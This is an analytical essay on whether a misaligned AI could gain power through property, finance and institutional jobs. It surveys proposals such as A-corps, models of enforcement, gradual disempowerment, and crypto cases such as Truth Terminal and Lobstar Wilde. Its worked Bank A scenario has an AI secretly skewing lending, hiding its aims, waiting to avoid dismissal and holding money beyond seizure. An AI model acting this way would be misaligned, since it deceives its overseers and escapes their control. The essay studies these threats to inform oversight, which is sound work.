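Russia could imprison Khodorkovsky, and the East India Company's directors lived within reach of Parliament. An AI has no body to arrest, so its property may be the main thing the law can threaten. To make use of this, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose in *How to Count AIs* a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name.

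Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, which an AI would need to spend the A-corp's money or sign a contract for it. The AI in charge could pass narrower permissions to other AI systems, such as the right to make purchases of up to $100. A public registry would record the human owners and the permissions, and a seller could check them in a fraction of a second. The law would require AI agents that do business in public to use an A-corp, and businesses to check that they do.

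If Harrow Storage were an A-corp, its AI would have to buy the warehouse with Harrow's certificate. A court that later found something wrong would know which company had acted, who owned it and what else it held. Arbel and colleagues say the legal system could then confiscate a misaligned A-corp's assets and close it down. They think this threat would usually be enough. An AI cannot run without computing power, so the AI systems in charge would be careful not to break the law or share control with an AI that might. An AI that escaped by copying itself elsewhere would be "effectively unbanked", and sellers of computing power would prefer customers they could sue.

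The threat works only if people would carry it out, and a simple model by the economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows what that depends on. An AI that cares nothing for people wants zinc, which people own. It gets E_a if it buys the zinc, S_a if it steals the zinc and nobody responds, and −P_a if it steals and people take the zinc back and punish it. Thompson assumes that

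S_a > E_a > −P_a,

so the AI would most like to steal unpunished, and would least like to steal and suffer the punishment. People lose H_h if they let a theft pass, and C_h if they go to the trouble of responding. They will respond only if C_h is less than H_h. If it is, the AI expects a response and buys the zinc. If responding costs more than the theft, the threat is empty and the AI steals.

Suppose the zinc is worth $10 million. If recovering it costs $2 million, people will recover it. If recovering it means switching off an AI that saves them $50 million a year, they may accept the loss. Premise 3 therefore becomes less likely to hold as people come to depend on the AI, even if their courts and police stay as strong as before.

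Critics worry that A-corps would give a misaligned AI the resources to turn on people later. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that it is better for it to do so where courts can see. They add that other A-corps, which profit from trade and order, would have reasons to help stop it. This is reasonable, but courts can confiscate only what the A-corp still has. They cannot take back research the AI has already paid for, or make the people it hired forget what they built. An AI planning a single decisive act would also have little reason to care about losing its money afterwards.

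*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar case for AI property, and likewise predicts that other AI systems would help suppress one that attempts a takeover, since they could match its speed. But it would give an AI ownership of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the computing resources it needs to exist, and would make these rights as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. This is meant to remove what the paper considers an AI's main motive for a takeover, the fear that people will turn it off. Taken literally, the proposal would also stop courts from confiscating what an AI needs to exist, a power that Arbel and colleagues rely on.

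### When nobody can tell whose property it is

The same paper by Arbel and colleagues contains some of the best material against premise 4. It opens with an imaginary household in 2030, whose owner lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive and say the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, the rest insist they acted properly, and nobody can identify the one that authorised the connection.

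Registration would help with this only where people use it, and Arbel and colleagues list reasons why many would not do so voluntarily. An AI might present false credentials. A money launderer does not want to know who they are dealing with, and an ordinary business may prefer not to ask, because checking costs money and might drive away a customer. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law would have to impose heavy penalties on sellers as well as on AI systems. Even then, enforcement would depend on catching the sellers who didn't check.

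*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers AI systems that copy themselves and earn money after losing any clear link to an owner. It proposes bounties and government subsidies for capturing them and bringing them back under somebody's ownership. A bounty would give private hunters a reason to look where the police had not. But the hunters would have to recognise an ownerless AI among many ordinary businesses, and whoever caught a misaligned one would own it, which might not make anyone safer.

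Whether the authorities could freeze or seize money that an AI had hidden is a separate and large practical question. Attribution is a smaller problem for machines and buildings than it seems, because police who believe that a warehouse contains something dangerous don't have to work out who owns it before raiding it. They need to know where it is and what is inside. Enforcement is harder when an AI's property looks like everyone else's. If 1,000 companies might be fronts and only ten are, a government must either leave the ten alone or also raid 990 innocent owners, most of whom will go to court.

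### When states disagree

Premise 3 is worded as if the people who control enforcement would act together, but they belong to nearly 200 states with different interests. Some of Yukos's foreign assets survived because Dutch courts did not follow Russian ones. In 2004 three African governments acted against Mann's plot, but Britain, which had received reports of it in late January, did not prevent it. Even within the United States, courts in California and Washington reached opposite results about Anthropic.

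A misaligned AI could exploit such differences by making itself useful to one government while another pursued it. It might pay taxes, run industries or offer military research. Tilly's history suggests that competing rulers find these offers hard to refuse. They might also doubt a rival's warnings about the AI, since the rival would have strong reason to call a valuable AI dangerous.

An AI sheltered this way would depend on its host as much as one in a headquarters that a state had built. The host would probably watch it closely, having heard what it did elsewhere. In Winters's terms, it would be a rich subject of a sultanistic ruler, as Khodorkovsky was. Its position would improve only if the host came to need it too much to punish it, which in Thompson's model means that C_h exceeds H_h. Disagreement between states therefore gives an AI time and perhaps a second chance to make itself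 indispensable, but it does not give the AI any force of its own.

### When machines replace disloyal soldiers

Wagner and the Bengal Army were created with money or by a state, but then acted on their own wishes. An AI that commanded robots would not have to worry about its soldiers' opinions. If machines could fight as well as people, the size of a rich owner's army would depend on factories rather than recruitment, which would remove one of Tilly's reasons why populous states defeated rich cities.

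The change would also affect the states that are supposed to seize the AI's property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) draws on Tilly's argument that rulers built more inclusive institutions because they relied on their citizens. Even tax collection and public order depend on most people complying willingly, and both democracies and dictatorships work through human officials. If AI systems take over those jobs, states may have less reason to serve their citizens. On this view, premise 2 could gradually become less true even if no AI owned anything. The police would still obey the state, but fewer and fewer people would take part in its work.

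This reply does not fully show that money gives an AI power, however, because the AI would have to acquire the machines before anyone stopped it. A factory that makes armed robots is much harder to explain than a warehouse full of computers, and governments regulate weapons far more strictly than servers. Major states could also outspend the AI. The reply is stronger if the AI takes control of weapons that a state already owns, but then its force comes mainly from access to military systems, not from money.

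### The same premise applied to human owners

Some writers start from the same premise, that ownership depends on enforcement, but conclude that humans will lose their property to AI systems. They are replying to people who expect human owners to stay rich after AI automates all work. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that if AI makes the world more stable and lets people control the wealth they pass on, inequality between humans will become extreme unless governments tax capital worldwide. They assume that humans will still own the capital.

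*on owning galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that property rights always rest on some level of violence and power, so they will not survive the arrival of an AI more powerful than every state. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. Several AI systems might agree to respect each other's property, but humans would not be parties to the agreement. The blogger thezvi makes the same point in *Dos Capital* and quotes Yudkowsky, who compares human title deeds to a claim of ownership written in crayon and waved at the sea. Thezvi also notes that groups have often respected each other's wealth while seizing that of people who had lost political power.

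This argument is compatible with the one about a hostile AI because both rest on the premise that an owner without force loses to whoever has it. They differ over who that will be. People control the armies today, so an AI that owned a warehouse could lose it to them, but if AI systems controlled the armies, people who own shares could lose those instead. The enforcement argument is therefore reassuring only if people keep control of the police and armed forces, and it gives no reason to expect that they will.

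*The case for AI property rights*, a blog post by guive, argues that both sides overstate the importance of force. The other 49 states could easily take Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion, but they don't, mainly because every other owner in America would then wonder who was next, and the economy would suffer badly. On this view, secure property rights solve a coordination problem, and AI systems that own property would avoid robbing humans for fear of undermining their own rights. guive accepts that this would fail with a single dominant AI, or with AI systems so good at cooperating that they could rob humans without mistrusting each other. The post's clearest example of how badly property protection can fail is the colonisation of Tasmania, where Europeans took everything from a people they did not negotiate with.

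The Alaska argument could also apply to the property of a law-abiding AI, because seizing it would worry other AIs that owned property and the people who traded with them. The argument is much weaker for an openly hostile AI. Governments already confiscate the assets of drug traffickers and terrorists, and few shopkeepers fear for their own property as a result. The seizure of Yukos's assets did frighten investors, but mainly because so many of them thought the tax case was a pretext.

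Thompson is also fairly optimistic about human owners, even if the AI is too strong to punish. It may leave people something if they could flee to a rival AI, or if it wants them to keep producing things it can take later. People could also refuse to produce more than they need to live on, and so push the AI to pay for goods before they are made. The worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor flee, and that the AI cares little about the future. But all these protections assume that human work is still worth something to the AI. thezvi expects it may not be, once machines can do every job for less than it costs to feed a person.

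Humans could also lose their economic position without anyone seizing their wealth. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, beren (2024) expects the human share of capital to shrink even if the rule of law holds, as the landed aristocracy's share did during the Industrial Revolution. New kinds of capital grow fastest, and existing owners cannot buy into all of them or work out exactly how much each AI could afford to pay. Some of the profit therefore goes to the AI systems, which reinvest it. If existing owners capture 99% of the value in each economic generation, their share after *n* generations is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below half after 69. beren thinks the historical rate of capture is probably below 50%, and at 50% the share is about 6% after four generations.

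This process could make AI systems rich with the state's full protection, because they would have earned the money lawfully. beren expects human political power to outlast human economic power, so governments might still be able to tax or confiscate the AI systems' earnings. But by then the AI systems would own most of the economy.

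## The case that an AI working inside institutions needs no enforcement of its own

The enforcement argument concerns what an AI owns, so it does not directly apply to an AI that owns nothing. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve business loans, and the system approves one for a new factory. The bank owns the debt, the borrower owns the factory, and the courts will enforce the contract between them. The system has helped decide what gets built, and the state protects the factory as it would any other company's property.

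People who hold this third position expect AI to gain control of resources mainly through jobs that companies and governments willingly hand over, because AI will do them better or more cheaply. They disagree among themselves about whether the AI has to intend any harm.

### With and without bad intentions

In the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), no AI is trying to hurt anyone. Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure over short periods. It is easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI improves, he expects institutions to get more of what they measure and less of what they wanted. Investors will still own shares in profitable companies, but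 when they try to use the profits to change something, their advisers will merely persuade them that they have succeeded.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano compared humanity in this situation to a person who is very rich on paper. The person gives instructions, but nothing happens, and they cannot find out who is responsible. Nobody has seized the money, and a court would still confirm that the person owns it.

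In the second part of *What failure looks like*, some AI systems do want influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and a system that wanted influence would perform well to get it. Once at work, it would make itself useful and look harmless, perhaps by earning money for its owners or giving sensible policy advice. It would turn on people only when they could no longer recover from correlated defection, in which many AI systems in different roles turn against their operators at about the same time. Christiano thinks this would probably happen during a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis.

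*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how automated companies could escape government control mainly through competition. Critch imagines management software so good that companies let it run them. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, electricity and robots, until they need nothing from anyone else. In one variant the banks automate too, because human bankers cannot keep up with the transactions. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society, but countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against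 them and the people who depend on them.

Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He argues that correcting a single company or AI system would likewise not change where the economy was heading. But his story also depends on the systems having the wrong goals. He describes their real objectives as opaque networks of parameters, shaped by whatever made companies productive early in the boom. Competition explains why the boards stopped checking, but a system that served its shareholders would presumably have warned them before the food and water ran out.

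*Gradual Disempowerment* makes the argument that relies least on bad intentions, which is that society can gradually stop serving human interests even while each AI system does what its operator specified. About 70% of US output goes to consumer spending and about 60% of output pays for labour, so most companies have to sell things that people want and employ people to make them. If AI does the work and chooses the investments and suppliers, companies will depend much less on people. Humans might stay comfortable while losing their say over what the economy produces or, in the worse case, be unable to afford land and energy. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar outcome in government, where people keep their votes and formal authority while automated systems allocate the resources.

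*Takeover Not Required* (MIRI, 2025) describes an AI whose goals are incompatible with human survival but which needs no hostile act to gain power. MIRI is the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, but the essay gives only the views of its author, Duncan Sabien. It predicts that people will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically" to the power grid, the financial system and the internet, because they connect the best available AI to anything that makes money or saves lives. Any system that eventually becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone will therefore probably be one that already runs much of the economy.

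Sabien illustrates the pressure with two investment firms that use equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm earns far more because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

Day trading is a favourable example for this argument because speed matters so much. A loan for a factory takes months to arrange, and another week of checking costs the bank little. Trusting software blindly can also ruin a firm. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, and the firm needed a rescue within days. Competition therefore pushes firms to drop only the checks that cost more than the mistakes they catch, so a good deal of oversight could survive in slower kinds of finance. Checks against rare disasters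 are more likely to be dropped, because they appear to catch nothing for years.

A lending system that does harm only because it follows a bad measure will accept a better one, but a system that seeks influence will treat the new measure as information about what its overseers can see.

### Five years of lending at Bank A

Suppose Bank A lends £10 billion a year to businesses, and 5% of it goes to data centres and robot factories. The bank then puts a misaligned AI in charge of approving credit. The AI wants the world to contain more machines that AI systems could run, so it raises that share by three percentage points a year, from 8% in its first year to 20% in its fifth. Over the five years it lends these industries

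(8% + 11% + 14% + 17% + 20%) × £10 billion = £7 billion,

compared with £2.5 billion at the old share. If the loans cover 60% of the cost of each project, the additional £4.5 billion supports £7.5 billion of building.

| Step | Who acts | Where a person could notice or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the job | Bank A's board lets the AI approve loans | The board could cap lending to any one industry, or leave large loans to staff |
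| Choosing borrowers | The AI rates the favoured industries slightly too highly | Loan officers could rescore a sample of approvals and rejections |
| Paying out | Borrowers sign contracts and Bank A transfers the money | Borrowers could decline, and the bank's lawyers could question the terms |
| Building | Construction firms build, and the electricity company connects the sites | Planning officials could refuse permission, and the electricity company could refuse a connection |
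| Reviewing the results | Auditors and regulators examine the bank's loans | They could ask why the share has quadrupled |
| Running the sites | Borrowers put AI systems in charge of the machines | Directors could keep human managers and a way to cut the power |

People can stop the process at every step, but none of them has much reason to. The loans are legal and the borrowers want them. Planning officials see one building rather than the bank's whole loan book. Regulators do see the whole book, but if demand for computing is growing, other banks will be making similar loans and the AI's explanation will sound reasonable.

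*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) discusses this kind of difficulty in groups of AI agents. An agent usually knows things that its supervisor does not, which is harmless while they want the same outcome. When they want different outcomes, the result is "agency loss", a gap between what the supervisor intended and what the system does. At Bank A, the borrowers may repay every loan on time, so a board that judges the AI by profits and defaults could find its work excellent and miss the gap.

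The same loan book could arise innocently, because an AI that learned from repayment records during a boom might favour whichever industries were booming. Better evidence would be a run of errors in one direction, with the AI repeatedly choosing weak data centre projects over stronger applications from other businesses, but the bank would have to look for it.

The £7.5 billion overstates the AI's influence because Bank A's competitors would have financed many of the good projects anyway. The AI makes a difference mainly by funding projects that other banks would reject, and those are more likely to fail and attract attention. Its influence would be greater if many banks used copies of the same system. Ten banks of this size would redirect £45 billion, and a borrower wrongly rejected by one would probably be rejected by the other nine.

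A larger problem for the AI is that it has spent the bank's money on things other people control. The data centres rent computing power to their customers, and the robot factories make what their customers order. The borrowers decide which AI systems run those sites, so the lending system gains physical power only if they end up using systems that share its goals. Its loans have increased the number of machines that a misaligned AI might one day control.

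### What the job allows

The most direct objection to the third position is that an AI in a job has only the powers of that job. An AI chief executive might negotiate a merger, but if it told the company's chemists to make nerve gas, they would call the police. Staff follow its instructions because the instructions look like ordinary business and the board has told staff to follow them.

The board can also withdraw the authority it gave the AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics of principals and agents and the common law of agency to AI agents. Under agency law, the person who gives an agent authority can normally take it away. Bank A's board could do so in one meeting, after which staff would stop processing the AI's approvals. Unlike Prigozhin, whose men followed him when he turned against the state that was paying them, a credit system has no one who would side with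 it against the bank.

Some jobs, though, come with wide discretion. A large technology company can buy a robotics firm without explaining why in detail, and journalists and investors will probably suggest good reasons for the purchase. An AI running such a company could do anything people thought a bold chief executive might do.

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether more capable agents are dangerous to the people they serve. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano, draws on the large economic literature on agents who fail their employers. He asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help to manage a fortune or a kingdom. Hanson suspects that the child would do better, not worse, with cleverer helpers.

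Stuart Armstrong takes up the example in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. England had a king of that age in 1483, Edward V. His uncle Richard became his protector, took the throne within three months and had the boy confined in the Tower of London, where he disappeared. Economic models of agency usually assume that courts will enforce contracts, so they do not cover a protector who can overrule the courts. But Richard was a powerful nobleman with armed followers. A lending AI is more like a royal treasurer with the same ambitions but no soldiers, who would have had a much harder time taking the throne.

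### Hidden and open use of financial control

An AI uses financial control secretly when people can see its decisions but don't know their purpose, and openly when it continues after they find out. Bank A's system could work secretly for five years with the full support of the courts. If it announced its aims and approved £2 billion for a company with no business, staff would refuse to send the payment, and a court could freeze any money that had already left.

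An AI in a financial job is probably most powerful while nobody knows that it is misaligned, whereas military power still works when everyone knows what it is for. To stay hidden, the AI can do only what a loyal one might plausibly have done. Bank A's system can add three percentage points a year, but a jump from 5% to 90% would draw the directors' attention. A hidden AI also has to keep doing its real job well, so most of its decisions have to serve the bank.

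The board can dismiss the AI and stop the next loan, but the data centres the AI has already financed will remain. Most of their owners, however, are ordinary companies that would help the police if they learned that something on their premises was dangerous. The AI's past decisions are much more useful to it if other AI systems run the sites and the owners no longer understand how the sites work.

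An AI that expects to lose its job if exposed has a strong reason to wait. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano describes a world in which AI systems make most trades and run most investment firms. They also manage factories and data centres, and would fight any war. Each system behaves well because the others would help people stop it if it misbehaved, but if enough of them misbehave at once, joining in becomes the better choice. Christiano compares this to a coup, in which people's willingness to take part depends on how many others they expect to join. A war could trigger such a shift by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond.

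In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Richard Ngo objects that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police one another. Ngo points out that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Another commenter answers that something similar happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. But those commanders had troops, whereas an AI that runs an investment fund would be risking everything on systems elsewhere that had access to force.

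Carl Shulman complains in a comment on the same essay that Christiano's wording leads readers to overlook the robot armies. Shulman argues that however the story begins, it ends with AI controlling the means of coercion. Christiano agrees that armies matter in the second part of his story and says control of the military is a central example of what he means by influence. On this reading, an AI inside an institution needs no enforcement of its own as long as people trust it. Once people stop trusting it, it needs the enforcers to side with it or to be AI systems that have also defected.

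### When withdrawal becomes expensive

Defenders of the third position reply that taking the job back may do people too much harm. Sabien gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100. Removing the AI would only return the hospital to its recent level of care, but everyone involved would see it as letting 100 people die each week. Each new generation of AI increases what people would lose by going back. In Thompson's model of theft and punishment, this is the point at which people lose more by responding than by putting up with the harm.

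Suppose Bank A once had 500 loan officers who each handled £20 million of lending a year, and five years later it has only 50. If the board switches the AI off, the bank can lend £1 billion a year instead of £10 billion, and customers such as Harrow may be unable to renew their loans. Hiring would help, but *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people and companies will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so there may be few trained loan officers to hire.

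The board could install a different AI instead. Sabien notes that AI is making it cheaper to switch software, and that most organisations readily move to a better system. This weakens the reply, because a bank that cannot manage without AI may easily manage without one particular AI. Withdrawal is truly difficult only if the alternatives are untrustworthy too, perhaps because developers trained them all in similar ways. In the 2021 interview, Christiano adds that by the time people want to choose someone else, the AI systems may have taken over the means of making that choice. At a bank, this might include the systems that assess suppliers and control access to the accounts.

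A shutdown across the whole economy would be harder to agree on. Sabien recounts that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered switching off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, and Americans instead voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute. Sabien accepts that people will give up more for their own survival than for a tribute, but doubts that enough of them would believe in the danger, since a shutdown that killed people and cost billions of dollars would provoke organised opposition.

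The response to covid suggests that this is too pessimistic. In the spring of 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks, at enormous cost and despite fierce opposition. But hospitals were visibly filling up. When a lending system's borrowers repay on time, people see no comparable warning, so they might not act until the danger is obvious.

A high cost is also different from a permanent loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A bank that would have a terrible year without its AI still has a realistic way to regain influence, and so does a government that can order the bank to switch the AI off and send people to enforce the order.

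That may stop being true if AI systems also do the work of the people the government would send. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that human soldiers and police can refuse orders. Governments may see automated forces as more obedient, but if those forces are misaligned too, an order to shut down the banks' AI systems would have to be carried out by misaligned machines. Christiano imagines military leaders issuing an order that has no effect, then trying to respond and having the response fail in the same way.

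## Could an AI keep money that others want to freeze or seize?

A lending system at Bank A loses access to money the day the board dismisses it. A misaligned AI that expected to be dismissed might therefore want its own money, held where nobody could take it. How well that would work depends a lot on the kind of money. Suppose the AI behind Harrow Storage controls £1 million, and the police want to stop it from spending any.

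### Bank deposits, stablecoins and Bitcoin

If the million is a bank deposit, the police need only one order to one bank. The bank already knows who its customer is, because governments require banks to check, and it can freeze the account almost at once.

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. A company usually issues it and promises to exchange it for ordinary money. The tokens move on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update by agreement, so users can pay each other without asking the issuer. But the biggest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block particular addresses, the ledger's equivalent of account numbers. If Tether blocked Harrow's address, the tokens would stay there, but the AI could not send them to anyone.

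Bitcoin has no issuer. The holder spends it by signing a payment with a private key, a long secret number, and the network accepts any payment with a valid signature. The police therefore have nobody they can order to freeze the money. They can still take it if they get the key, and they can follow every payment on the public ledger.

Many people who own bitcoin leave it with an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrencies for ordinary money. The exchange then holds the keys and owes the customer the bitcoin, as a bank owes its customer a deposit. On 6 February 2026, the South Korean exchange Bithumb meant to give some customers small cash prizes, but staff entered the amounts in bitcoin instead of won. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*, 249 people received 620,000 bitcoin, worth about 56 trillion won, or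 roughly $40 billion. Bloomingbit's *Bithumb* reports that the exchange blocked all the affected accounts within 40 minutes and took back 618,212 of the coins. It could do this because the prizes existed only in its own books. If Bithumb had sent real bitcoin to private wallets, it would have had to ask the 249 recipients to return it.

| | Who can freeze it | Who can reverse a payment | Who can identify the holder | Where the holder must exchange it |
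|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | The bank, often on the orders of a court or government | The bank in some cases; after settlement, a court can order repayment | The bank | Almost nowhere, since most sellers accept it |
| Stablecoin | The issuer, if it has kept that power | Nobody can cancel the transfer, but some issuers can confiscate the tokens | The issuer or an exchange, if the holder has dealt with it directly | At an exchange or the issuer, unless the seller accepts tokens |
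| Bitcoin at an exchange | The exchange | The exchange, while the payment is only in its own books | The exchange | At the exchange, for most purchases |
| Bitcoin in a private wallet | Nobody, though anyone with the key can move it | Nobody, unless most of the network agrees | Investigators, if they can link the address to a person | At an exchange, for most purchases |

An AI that wants physical power would need to buy buildings and machines, and most sellers want bank money. Even successful thieves have this problem. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the thieves who took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025 will probably try to end up with a government currency such as dollars or euros. The authorities can freeze the funds at several points before then, but they have to act quickly.

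### Why cryptocurrency makes an AI harder to stop

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that cryptocurrency creates kinds of AI harm that ordinary money does not. They imagine a person who tells an AI agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules.

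If an AI agent collects money from victims through a bank account, the bank can halt the payments and tell the police whose account it is. If the agent instead uses a smart contract on a blockchain, usually nobody can change or delete the contract, including the agent that wrote it, so the contract may go on collecting money after somebody has switched the agent off. The address that receives the money may not lead to any person, and investigators may be unable to tell whether they are looking for a human or an AI.

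Marino and Juels add that smart contracts make it easier for an agent to find suppliers. A contract can release payment automatically once the seller has delivered, so the two sides don't have to trust each other or rely on a court. A company selling computing power this way might not know that its customer was an AI. This directly challenges the view that agreements need enforcement. Smart contracts work fairly well for goods that a program can check, such as access to a computer. They work less well for a warehouse, because a program cannot check whether the roof leaks, and the buyer still depends on the land registry and the police after paying.

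The paper also concedes that governments can exert control through exchanges, companies that keep customers' keys, and stablecoin issuers. The ledger is public, so tracing sometimes works, and networks have occasionally reversed transactions. Marino and Juels think users can often avoid these controls by choosing laxer companies or countries, but they accept that the controls would make the harms milder. Several of their proposals rely on the same controls. They suggest, for example, that stablecoin issuers could ask for proof of human approval before letting an unusual payment through.

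The argument seems strongest for fraud that begins and ends on a blockchain, because the money never has to pass anyone who could stop it. An AI that wants a site has to move its money off the blockchain, and the controls apply at that point. As the paper points out, growing use of stablecoins weakens this reply. If a builder accepts tokens and can pay its own suppliers with them, nobody has to use an exchange. The issuer could still freeze the tokens, but only if it learned which addresses to block.

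### Agents that lost their money

The AI agents that have held cryptocurrency so far have had more trouble with mistakes and thieves than with governments. In February 2026 Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 and the goal of turning it into $1 million. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes what followed. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent began giving small amounts to people who asked. One man asked for the equivalent of a few hundred dollars for an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him all its tokens, about 53 million, which had a market value of $441,000.

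Pash later explained that a crash had wiped the agent's recent memory, including its record of already owning a large stock of tokens. It bought a few more to give away, mistook its whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it. No bank could recall the payment. The man sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, less than a tenth of their supposed value, probably because there were too few buyers. Reports of AI millionaires can mislead for the same reason, since the market price of an obscure token is a poor guide to what its owner could buy.

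The agent recovered surprisingly well. The story made its token popular, and trading fees soon lifted its balance above $300,000.

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 units of the currency ether, worth roughly $100,000, in March 2025. Its maintainer, known as 0rxbt, told followers that an intruder had got into the agent's control dashboard, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes the agent as writing instead that it "got baited" into sending the money, and notes that the agent also seemed to give the wrong total. After the loss, the maintainer's team moved the agent's keys to new servers, so people had control of its money all along.

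### Who owned Truth Terminal's fortune

Truth Terminal, the most famous rich AI, never had a wallet that it could use by itself. It is a language model that the researcher Andy Ayrey trained on his conversations with another AI and allowed to post on X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it about $50,000 in bitcoin. Traders then created a token called GOAT, inspired by its posts, and sent it some. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (Lazar, 2024) reports that Truth Terminal held about 1.93 million GOAT, which was worth just over $1 million when the price reached $0.52.

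Lazar, a philosopher, says that people who tried to trick Truth Terminal into sending them money were wasting their time, because the model could act only through Ayrey. Ayrey wrote at the time that he managed the wallet. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* says that the tokens counted as Ayrey's personal property under existing law, which gave him a tax problem. He responded by setting up a foundation to manage them. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% as Truth Terminal Dumps Fartcoin for Goatseus Maximus* reports that Ayrey regards the foundation as a temporary legal stand-in for the AI. The model has therefore never owned the money, which belonged to Ayrey before the foundation took over managing it.

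Ayrey's own behaviour may be more relevant to takeover than the wallet. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, he said the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. Karnofsky expects a misaligned AI to recruit human allies, and this is a mild version of that. But Ayrey also chose which of the model's outputs to develop, so it is hard to say which of them had more influence over the other.

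No country is known to let an AI own a bank account or a company in its own right. Lazar explains that the law generally treats an AI agent as software operated by the person who deploys it. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that expressly deny AI legal personhood. Banks must identify their customers and, when a customer is a company, usually the people who own or control it.

An AI can still run a company in practice. Since 2021 Wyoming has let some companies hand their management to algorithms, but the company, not the algorithm, owns the property. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might permit a company with no human members, whose founding agreement bound it to follow a program's decisions. Many states' laws would dissolve a company that went long without members, and no court seems to have tested the idea. The A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose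 would be more orderly, but they would have human owners.

A holder of cryptocurrency does not have to be a legal person, so an AI with a private key can spend the coins as freely as anyone. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, notes that when regulators wrote the rules, they did not expect software to carry out transactions with no human involved. But the AI has no legal remedy if somebody takes the coins. A thief who emptied Lobstar Wilde's wallet would have been stealing from Pash, who could go to the police. An AI that had escaped its developers would have nobody to report a theft, and if it found someone willing, the report would help the police find the AI.

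### How much people get back

Five cases show how often people manage to stop or undo large transfers. The victims and owners were all people or companies, and the cases can't include thefts that nobody noticed.

| Case | Sum at stake | What people stopped or took back |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank theft, 2016 | $951 million | $850 million stopped, about $35 million recovered |
| London Metal Exchange nickel trades, 2022 | About $12 billion | All cancelled |
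| Bybit theft, 2025 | $1.5 billion | $48 million recovered, $31 million frozen |
| Prince Group bitcoin, 2025 | About $15 billion | All in US custody |
| Kelp DAO theft, 2026 | $292 million | $71 million frozen |

In February 2016 hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and ordered 35 payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank carried out five, worth $101 million, and held back the rest. Another bank questioned a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka because the recipient's name was misspelled, and Bangladesh got that money back. The remaining $81 million reached Manila, and most of it had left the accounts there before the receiving bank froze them. Bangladesh recovered about $15 million from the Philippines and has spent years in court over the rest. The thieves kept about $66 million, or 7% of what they had tried to take.

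The thieves who robbed Bybit did much better. Eighteen months after the theft, Bybit (2026) announced that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million, together only about 5% of the loss. Bybit had also obtained a US court order that forbids anyone holding identified stolen coins from moving them. The order binds exchanges that obey American courts, but it cannot physically prevent someone with the keys to a private wallet from moving the coins.

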